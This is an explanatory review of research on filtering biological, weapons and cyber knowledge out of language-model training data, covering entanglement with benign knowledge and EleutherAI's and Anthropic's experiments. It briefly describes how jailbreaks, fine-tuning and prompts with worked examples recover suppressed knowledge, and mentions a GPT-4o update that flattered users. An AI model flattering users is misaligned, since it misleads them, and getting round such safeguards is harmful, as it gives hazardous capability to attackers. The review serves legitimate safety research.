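# Does filtering dangerous knowledge out of AI models still work when it is entangled with benign knowledge?

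## What is dangerous-knowledge filtering, and when is hazardous content entangled?

Dangerous-knowledge filtering is the attempt to keep an AI language model from learning or giving out information that could help someone do serious harm, such as knowledge about biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Developers screen either the text a model learns from or the text that passes between a finished model and its users.

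A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge corpus of web pages, papers, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. The corpus for Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, contained 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nobody selects the facts individually, and anything that helps predict the text can end up in the weights, including material the developer would rather have left out. The second stage, post-training, uses far less data and turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. Most of a model's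 knowledge seems to come from pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support this.

Developers can filter hazardous content at two points. Pretraining data filtering removes selected text from the corpus before the model trains on it. An output classifier is a separate model that checks a deployed model's inputs or answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. A developer can correct an output classifier while the model is in service, but a mistake in the corpus filter may only become apparent at the end of a long training run. Casper and colleagues note that fixing it may then require retraining the model from scratch.

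### Why filter the corpus at all?

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, although letting the model learn everything and then teaching it to refuse would be simpler than filtering. Users can extract that knowledge with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around the refusal) or with fine-tuning (a short period of further training on chosen examples). Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026) review that work in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and find that current methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning aimed at recovering the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, an account by the non-profit research group EleutherAI of its own filtering experiments, rests on the intuition that if a model never learned a hazardous subject, removing its refusals gives an attacker very little.

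The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any output classifier that came with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

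A model can still learn hazardous material after it has been filtered out of the training corpus. Casper and colleagues write that a determined user can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. The usual measure of that difficulty is the recovery cost, the further training needed to bring a filtered model back to the unfiltered model's performance on the hazardous subject.

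### The basic terms, with medicine as the example

Rathi and Radford set out to train models that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology. Medicine was their forget domain, the knowledge a filter is meant to keep out, and biology was part of the retain domain, the knowledge the model is meant to keep. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a hazardous one. Medicine suited this role because it is entangled with benign knowledge in a similar way.

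Rathi and Radford also deliberately chose biology as the knowledge their models should retain. They measured how well the models predicted medical articles from PubMed, and used biology articles from bioRxiv as an early warning, which they call a canary, because careless removal of medicine would hurt biology first. A test on philosophy papers alone could have missed the damage. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern when they filtered weapons-related text too aggressively at Anthropic, where the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

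The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that scores each piece of text by how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. The developer sets a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. A document-level filter removes whole documents, while a token-level filter removes or masks individual tokens and keeps the rest. Recall and precision measure how well either filter works. Recall is the share of forget-domain text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the text it removes that belongs to the forget domain.

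Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them medical and the rest biological. A filter removes 120 documents, of which 90 are medical. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The developer lowers the threshold to catch the ten medical documents the filter missed. Now the filter removes 250 documents, of which 98 are medical. Recall has risen to 98%, but precision has dropped to about 39%, and the model loses 152 biology documents instead of 30.

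A model that learns efficiently may pick up a good deal from the few hazardous documents a filter misses, a concern Rathi and Radford take from earlier work. The filter may also wrongly remove documents the model might have needed. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, describes the filtering rule as a balance between these two losses. How hard it is to limit both depends on the subject. If medical and biological documents looked nothing alike, one threshold would give both high recall and high precision.

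### Three forms of entanglement

Entanglement is the degree to which hazardous and benign knowledge share documents, facts or skills, so that removing one damages the other. In medicine and biology, they share all three.

The mildest form of entanglement is when hazardous and benign passages share a document. A biology article about a cell receptor may include two paragraphs on the drug that blocks it, and a document-level filter has to either keep those paragraphs or discard the whole article. Such short passages can teach a model more than one would expect. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional snatches of it in English training documents. Keeping French out with a document-level filter would have meant discarding a whole English page to remove one sentence. Still, the wanted and unwanted passages are separate pieces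 of text, so a finer filter can in principle remove one and keep the other.

A filter can't separate benign knowledge from hazardous knowledge when both rely on the same fact. For example, biology courses and clinics both use the fact that insulin lowers blood sugar, so a filter can only remove it from both or leave it in both. In hazardous subjects, whether a fact does harm depends on how someone uses it, which can't be determined from the text. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weak points in national plans against biological threats. The answer helps teachers and defenders but could also inform an attacker. They also observe that a model trained on virology papers might be more helpful for harmful biological work. A better classifier can't settle these cases, because someone has to decide whether to lose useful knowledge or accept the risk of misuse.

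Shared skills are even harder to filter out, because a skill need not come from any particular text. A model that has learned from biology papers how to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion will probably be able to judge a clinical trial in a similar way, even if the filter has removed every medical paper. A filter works on documents or tokens, but the developer cares about what the trained model can do. *DETER* notes that data selection only estimates which text contributes to learning in the target domain, so a model may still learn in that domain even under sophisticated selection. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practical settings from data that a filter has passed as benign.

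Hazardous subjects differ in how much of each form they contain. Filtering is easiest when the hazardous knowledge is a body of facts that has its own vocabulary and that other subjects seldom need. EleutherAI's filter for biological risk began with a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely occur outside the subject. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms passed, and they made up around 90% of the total. The remaining 10% included plenty of harmless text, but simple string matching was still useful as a first step.

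Rarity alone is not enough, however. Casper and colleagues read the existing studies as suggesting that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes entire scientific or engineering domains, but not when it targets a niche science topic. One plausible reason is that filtering out a niche topic leaves the rest of its field, including closely related facts, in the corpus.

Software flaws are a hard case for filtering because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and finding it takes the same understanding of how the program behaves. Google built an AI agent, Big Sleep, to help security researchers find unknown flaws. Bengio and colleagues relay a report that in 2025 it foiled an attempt to exploit one, but they also warn that such tools can help attackers. A filter could remove text written for attackers, but it could hardly remove the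 ordinary code, bug reports and repairs that teach a model to read programs closely, because these are among the data AI developers most want. Reflection, for example, built Beam specifically for coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with software tools).

Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cyber security as an example of capabilities so intertwined that the effect of filtering is still an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more broadly that researchers do not yet understand the types of capability for which data curation is effective.

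### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering for safety, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those adopting filtering. Developers have published few details. In its August 2025 model card for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI reported that it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, adds that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. For GPT-5, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks, further filtering to reduce personal information, and safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material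 involving minors, but it gave no amounts. Anthropic's published work, by Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment and makes no claim about the models the company sells. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no developer who reported filtering had described its method, the amount removed or the measured effect on capabilities. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that model cards still often omitted how much data developers had filtered and how much computing power they had used to do it.

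The 2026 releases have not changed this much. Meta said in April that the protections on its Muse Spark model begin with filtering its training data. Yet in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scores 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological risk, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta also judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached "high risk" before safeguards. The filter may have targeted something narrower than the test covers, or it may have failed to remove what it targeted. Outsiders can't tell which without an unfiltered version of the model to compare. Reflection's report on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, describes removing duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and personal data from the corpus. It doesn't say how much was removed or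 report any measured effects, and it leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

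## Why would entanglement make filtering harder?

Entanglement can defeat a filter in three ways. The classifier may fail to tell a hazardous document from a harmless one in the same field. A hazardous passage may appear in a document that people want the model to learn from. Or the model may learn a hazardous fact from text that any reasonable person would judge benign.

### When hazardous and benign documents look alike

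Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scores a classifier gives to benign documents from a neighbouring field follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the scores it gives to hazardous documents have the same spread around a higher mean. Let d be the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. The developer wants a recall of 95%. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer has to put the threshold there on the hazardous curve. That point is d − 1.645 standard deviations above the benign mean. The false-positive rate, the share of benign documents that the filter removes by mistake, is then:

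false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(d − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The table applies the formula to 10,000 benign neighbouring documents. It also shows the loss at 99% recall, where 2.326 replaces 1.645, and the recall a developer can reach while losing at most 100 benign documents.

| Distance between the means (d) | Benign documents lost at 95% recall | Benign documents lost at 99% recall | Recall if only 100 benign documents may go |
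|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 90 | about 470 | 95% |
| 2 | about 3,600 | about 6,300 | 37% |
| 1 | about 7,400 | about 9,100 | 9% |

Halving the distance from 4 to 2 multiplies the loss at 95% recall by about 40. The distance depends on both the classifier and the texts. A better classifier can increase it, but only as far as the texts differ.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) reports refusal rates that give a rough idea of the distance for virology. The baseline for the paper's own method was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, trained to refuse hazardous biology questions. When it had to write out its answers, it refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions in WMDP-Bio and 48.2% of the ordinary virology questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Those rates correspond to a distance of about 1.7 on the bell curves above. That is probably too pessimistic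 for a corpus filter, because the benign part of the baseline's training data consisted of general chat, common-sense questions and grade-school science, with no examples of virology questions it should answer. A classifier trained on both hazardous and benign virology should do better.

Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a question. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions. However, they drew that region in only two dimensions out of 5,120, and groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the full space.

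Even a few labelling errors can weaken a filter. Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped a growing share of them at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The first small increases in error weakened the filter considerably, while later increases did less additional harm. Even before any labels were flipped, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Random flips are also a mild test because they spread the errors evenly, whereas in an entangled field the errors would be concentrated where hazardous text most resembles ordinary research.

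### When a useful document contains a hazardous passage

Suppose a corpus holds 100 useful papers of 200 sentences each, and every paper contains two hazardous sentences. A document-level filter can keep all the papers and leave 200 hazardous sentences in the corpus, or remove all the papers and lose 19,800 harmless sentences. Adjusting the filter's threshold only changes how many papers it removes, and each removal still loses 198 harmless sentences. Identifying every hazardous sentence wouldn't help, because the filter can only keep or remove whole papers.

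EleutherAI's filter uses a term list to pick out suspicious documents, which a trained classifier then reviews. If a document fails the review, the filter removes the whole document. Casper and colleagues note that many benign documents were removed along with the hazardous ones.

Lee and colleagues' data suggest that such documents can mix different kinds of sentence, but are weaker evidence of how much dangerous material the documents contain. The researchers scored each sentence in 5,000 documents from a biology collection that others had compiled for models to forget. At their chosen threshold, which matched the hazardous questions they had used to train the model, 40.5% of the sentences counted as hazardous. That share ranges from 25% to 86% depending on the threshold, and the score measures only how much closer a sentence's wording is to one list of keywords than to another. In one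 passage about a common viral infection, the only sentence above the threshold lists the immune cells that keep the infection under control, which hardly anyone would call dangerous.

If the hazardous sentences can be separated from the surrounding text, a token-level filter can avoid this choice, but it still needs a classifier that can find them.

### When benign text carries the fact

Even if the classifier never makes a mistake and the filter removes exactly the hazardous sentences, the model may still learn a hazardous fact from the text that remains. Better labels can't fix this, because no sentence was mislabelled.

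A quantity from earlier research makes the difference precise. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a memorisation score, defined for a single training example:

memorisation score = P(correct when trained on all the data) − P(correct when trained on all the data except this example)

If the score is near zero, the model learns the same thing from the rest of the data, and removing the example has almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but the same subtraction makes sense for a hazardous fact and all the passages that state it. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time after ordinary training and 75% of the time after perfect filtering, the filter has lowered its accuracy by five percentage points. The remaining 75 points come from text that the filter was right to keep, or from guessing.

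Sometimes the benign text states the fact for another purpose. In *BLUR*, a benchmark for unlearning, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also serve as a weapon, so the question belongs to both the forget and the retain domain.

In other cases the benign text only implies the fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has supposedly forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, so the forgotten fact is easy to reconstruct. For this reason, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed a stricter standard, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if nobody can deduce it from the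 facts that remain.

Meeting that standard means giving up benign knowledge, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much. In its example from the Harry Potter novels, a model can still work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings after that fact is deleted, because it has also learned that Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both. Each parent provides a separate route to the answer, and deleting any one fact on a route breaks it. Deleting "Arthur is Ron's father" and "Molly is Ron's mother" would therefore break both. The method searches for the routes a model could use, weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, and finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every route, which mathematicians call a minimum cut.

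The number of harmless facts that must be cut along with an unwanted one measures entanglement through shared facts. Here it is two, and it grows with the number of independent routes to the unwanted fact. In tests on two models with around 30 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that removing the supporting facts produced deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, and that choosing them by minimum cut did less damage than removing all of them. Family relations link up much more neatly than laboratory knowledge, though, so we can't tell from this result how large the cut would be for a fact in virology. Wei and colleagues also had a separate, stronger model judge what followed from the remaining facts, which measures what a capable adversary could infer but not whether a filtered model would make the inference by itself.

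Some text may improve a model's performance on a subject without stating or implying any particular fact. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text containing medical knowledge, whereas they want to remove any text that improves medical performance, and some of that text contains no medical knowledge. They take their filter's success as a sign that the two kinds of text usually coincide.

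To find out whether a model learned hazardous knowledge from mislabelled documents or from text that even perfect labels would leave in, a developer could improve the labels and train again. If the model's score on hazardous knowledge keeps falling as the labels improve, labelling errors were the main problem. If the score levels off well above chance, the model is probably learning the hazardous knowledge from the text that remains after filtering.

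### What unlearning research found about overlap

Research on unlearning has studied overlap more directly than research on filtering has. It divides the training data into a forget set, which the model is supposed to forget, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is usually the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone, which is also what perfect filtering would produce.

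Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study measured how entangled the two sets were in the model's internal representation. Their entanglement score divides the spread within each set by the distance between them:

entanglement score = (variance of the retain set + variance of the forget set) ÷ (average squared distance of the two sets' means from the overall mean)

For the bell curves above, with equally many documents on each side, this is 8/d², which rises from 0.5 to 8 as d falls from 4 to 1. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, and every unlearning method they tried did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the images in the forget set did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a wrong label also changes the model's predictions for similar images it was meant to keep.

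Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a language model. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 42.7% of the hazardous questions and 34.3% of the ordinary virology questions in its own words. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, cut those figures to 8.4% and 24.7%. NPO, which trains the model to assign a lower probability to hazardous text, cut them to 2.5% and 5.4%. NPO suppressed more hazardous knowledge than RMU, but it also removed most of the ordinary virology knowledge. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran each comparison only once with free-form answers, but they tuned the settings of the methods they compared.

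An average over all retained knowledge can hide this sort of damage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forgotten material, and a remote part. In one setup, the model forgets a single subclass of images. The other subclasses in the same category are adjacent, and all other categories are remote. If 5% of the retain set is adjacent and accuracy on that part falls by 40 percentage points while remote accuracy is unchanged, the overall average drops by only two points.

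Hu and colleagues make a related complaint about the standard unlearning benchmarks, whose forget and retain questions come from very different subjects. They joined a question from each set into a single prompt and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question the unlearned model still gave. A model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity by gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse) scored 0.23 when asked the harmless question alone and 0.06 when it was joined with a hazardous one. Their main results don't include the original model's score on the joined questions, so part of the drop may come from asking for two answers at once.

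Not all of this applies to filtering, because unlearning alters a model that has already learned both subjects, and some of the damage comes from the alteration. Hu and colleagues write that a fully retrained model would behave predictably on their tests. In another experiment, they took the model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, trained it briefly on new text, and measured how much of its old answers to the hazardous questions came back. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.17 after training on general college biology, and to 0.15 after training on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Lorem Ipsum can't teach biology, so most of the recovery after biology training must have come from knowledge still in the weights, which a model that had never learned the material would not have.

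The unlearning results are therefore good evidence that hazardous and benign knowledge overlap inside models, and that researchers should look for damage close to the forget domain. They are weaker evidence about how much benign knowledge a model would lose if its training corpus were filtered.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

The most dangerous knowledge may also be the easiest to isolate. A general principle of biology appears in thousands of textbooks and articles, but a precise technical detail may appear in only a handful of papers, which could be removed with little loss of benign knowledge. Suppose that 20 documents contain such a detail and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each one independently. There is a 64% chance that at least one slips through, but only about an 8% chance that three or more do. The filter therefore usually succeeds if the model needs three exposures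 to learn the detail, but usually fails if one is enough. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because documents that present the detail in the same harmless-looking way will tend to be missed together. The argument would be stronger if filtered models lost rare details much more completely than common ones at the same recall, and weaker if a single missed document were often enough to teach the detail.

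Someone planning serious harm may also need many pieces of knowledge at once. If a project depends on ten facts and each independently has a 50% chance of surviving the filter, the chance that all ten survive is about one in a thousand. A filter that looks mediocre on individual questions could then be a serious obstacle. However, facts from the same subfield tend to survive or disappear together, and a person only needs the model to supply what they don't already know and can't find elsewhere. Researchers could test the argument by measuring how much filtering lowers performance on single questions and on tasks that combine many facts. A much larger drop on the combined tasks would support the argument, while a similar drop on both would suggest that the surviving knowledge comes in usable clusters.

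Finally, a developer may be able to replace the benign knowledge that the filter removes. If a strict filter discards half of the ordinary virology in a corpus, adding more virology that is clearly harmless could make up the difference. Rathi and Radford's results give this some support. When they made their filter stricter, the trade-off between lost medicine and retained knowledge improved in large enough models. They suggest that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the forget domain but leaves some neighbouring material, and that a large model can still learn enough from what remains. The stricter filters still lowered performance across the board, so the replacement was incomplete.

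An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that restoring benign knowledge can also bring back what a model was made to forget. After making an image model forget one group of images, they used a standard method to restore its accuracy on adjacent images while holding its average error on the forgotten ones constant. The model still began to recognise more and more of the forgotten images, because its error fell on those that resembled the restored images and rose on the rest. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by constraining how the errors were distributed as well as their average. A developer who adds benign text to a filtered corpus has no such constraint, although a filtered model also has no suppressed knowledge for the new text to restore. The argument for replacement would hold up if adding benign virology restored scores on ordinary virology while scores on hazardous virology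 stayed low. If both rose, the added text would be restoring the hazardous knowledge that the filter had removed.

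## What did the first experiments on biological and weapons knowledge find?

In August 2025 two groups published experiments in which they filtered hazardous text from a corpus, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered corpus. *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covered biology, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

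### How EleutherAI built its filters

EleutherAI first trained an unfiltered model as a baseline. It has 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage in which developers train a model on better and more specialised text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The researchers included more science than usual so that the baseline would know enough biology for filtering to have a measurable effect. They trained it only until it could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions.

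The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, settings and number of training tokens, and differed only in their data. Because filtering shrinks a corpus, the filtered models saw a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same token count.

EleutherAI built its filters from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had compiled, including those they used to write the questions. It used 15,231 of the papers to produce a list of terms and kept others for tuning and testing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text, then discarded those unrelated to biological risk in a second pass. The researchers kept a remaining term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in hazardous ones, which left 6,178 terms. Because this threshold is low, the list still contains ordinary research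 vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", and any two terms are enough to flag a document.

On labelled test papers, this blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test also included web pages.

The second component is a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which EleutherAI trained on 198,184 labelled documents to review what the blocklist had flagged. Some of the training documents were hazardous papers rewritten as lectures, magazine-style articles and exams, since the same knowledge can appear on the web in those forms. The classifier gives each part of a document a score between 0 and 1. The researchers removed a document if any part scored above 0.0105, a threshold they set low because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

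From these components they built two main filters:

- The strong filter uses only the blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing.
- The weak filter does exactly the same in the first stage. In annealing, it sends flagged documents to the classifier and removed only 4.96%. The researchers filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

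The two resulting models differ only in their last 50 billion tokens, or 9% of their training.

None of this used much computing power. Building the classifier and running it in both stages would add 0.83% to the compute needed to train one model, and the weak filter, which uses the classifier only in annealing, adds 0.61%. The larger drawback is that the filters also discard harmless text. In a small random sample of documents that the weak filter had removed, EleutherAI found a review of infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short.

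A more lenient filter gives a rough idea of how much harmless text the blocklist removed. When the researchers raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the first-stage documents instead of 8.42%. So by the classifier's scores, only about one in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed was more likely than not to be hazardous.

### What the filtered models still knew

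EleutherAI tested its models on two versions of WMDP-Bio, both with four possible answers per question, so guessing scores 25%. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and doesn't list the options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

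The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The scores below come from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The two classifier rows show models for which the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both stages.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
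|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the cloze version, the strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance, and the weak filter removed 84% of the baseline's lead over chance. The filters had less effect on the multiple-choice version, where the baseline was 18 points above chance. The weak filter halved that lead, and the strong filter removed 42% of it. Some of the remaining lead may come from cues in the answer options rather than knowledge of biology.

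The strong filter's slightly worse multiple-choice score is probably due to chance, since the gap between the two filters is about 12 questions out of 868 and each row describes a single trained model.

EleutherAI also tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. It trained the baseline and the weak-filter model further on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, which it had first screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so less exposure to the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

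The general tests show little damage. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The weak filter seems to have raised the average of the four tests by 1.8 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores were unstable in this experiment (the baseline's score dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing), so the gain is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

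The biology questions in MMLU are the most relevant to entanglement. EleutherAI reported results separately for high-school and college biology and for 53 subjects outside biology, but only in a bar chart without exact figures. It left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. It describes the filters' effect on general capabilities as minor, but its claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology. The overall MMLU score would barely reflect a loss in biology. If all 57 subjects count equally, a ten-point drop in both biology subjects would lower the overall score by only 0.35 points.

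The two classifier rows in the table show where some of the hazardous knowledge came from. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 raised the share of annealing documents removed from 2.0% to 5.0%. The cloze score fell from 29.4% to nearly chance, while MMLU barely changed. Much of the knowledge that survived the lenient filter must therefore have come from documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless, as one would expect if hazardous facts also appear in ordinary-looking papers. The researchers could still remove those papers with almost no measured harm to the model. EleutherAI came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

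Before annealing, when the unfiltered model had been trained only on the web corpus, it already scored 36.1% on the cloze version, almost the same as at the end of training. A developer who screened only the specialised scientific collections would therefore have missed most of the knowledge this test measures.

EleutherAI also tried to go further than filtering by training models on false information, but this failed. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, and mixed the results into the annealing text. One version had errors that a non-expert would miss, while the other was close to nonsense and full of references to school-level cell biology. The researchers hoped this would make the models even less useful to an attacker than filtering alone. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio. False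 statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. If so, benign biology could raise scores in the same way, and a small rise on WMDP-Bio doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything hazardous.

### Filtering compared with removal after training

Ordinary test scores alone would give a developer little reason to prefer filtering. EleutherAI compared its filters with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that adds small sets of trainable weights to several layers of a finished model. Training adjusts these weights to keep the model's internal states the same on benign text but turn them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, which disrupts later processing. A stronger variant adds latent adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker disturbs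 the internal states to bring the unwanted knowledge back and the model learns to resist these disturbances.

The stronger variant reduced the unfiltered model's score to 27.4% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and 24.4% on the cloze version. The multiple-choice score was lower than with either filter, and the cloze score equalled that of the strong filter. MMLU fell to 42.7%, a slightly larger loss than with filtering. When the researchers tried to draw out the knowledge through prompts alone, the filtered models were more resistant on average to prompts optimised by computer, but less resistant to prompts containing worked examples.

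Filtering held up better than circuit breaking under further training. EleutherAI trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on the collection of hazardous papers, about 305 million tokens in all, and averaged the results of four runs. The circuit-breaking model returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. The longest earlier study of this kind that the researchers list ran for 3,000 steps.

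They then repeated the experiment with harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio didn't change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is probably the best evidence that filtering and unlearning leave a model in different states. An unlearned model can recover a subject without seeing any relevant text, much as one regained some of its old answers after training on filler, but the filtered models had to learn the subject from relevant text.

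The filtered models never caught up after training on 305 million tokens of this material, which shows only that recovering the knowledge takes more than that. This is about 1/1,800 of the amount used in pretraining, and each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. EleutherAI concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could probably run several thousand. It therefore describes filtering as resistant to tampering and doesn't expect a filter to survive unlimited training on good data.

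It argues that the data would be the harder part to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous material might require rarer expertise. This is plausible but untested, and EleutherAI notes that nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it. The obstacle may be modest for a group with money and specialists, but it could stop someone who has neither.

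Combining circuit breaking with the weak filter lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 25.5%, practically chance, though the MMLU score fell 3.5 points from the baseline. The combination also withstood prompts with worked examples and helped in the open-book test, where filtering alone did little.

### Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues had no labelled set of documents for comparing classifiers, so they made one. For the benign documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, they had a version of the same model without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP, the benchmark family that includes WMDP-Bio.

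The researchers tried six ways of scoring documents. The method that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous things, and another learned from pairs of neighbouring words. A more elaborate method compared the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better. The two best methods used language models as classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written set of rules about harmful content, reached an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

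Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model. They tried adding the list of names and a second step in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied its rules. The list made no consistent difference. The second step worsened the results, and models trained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained without any filter.

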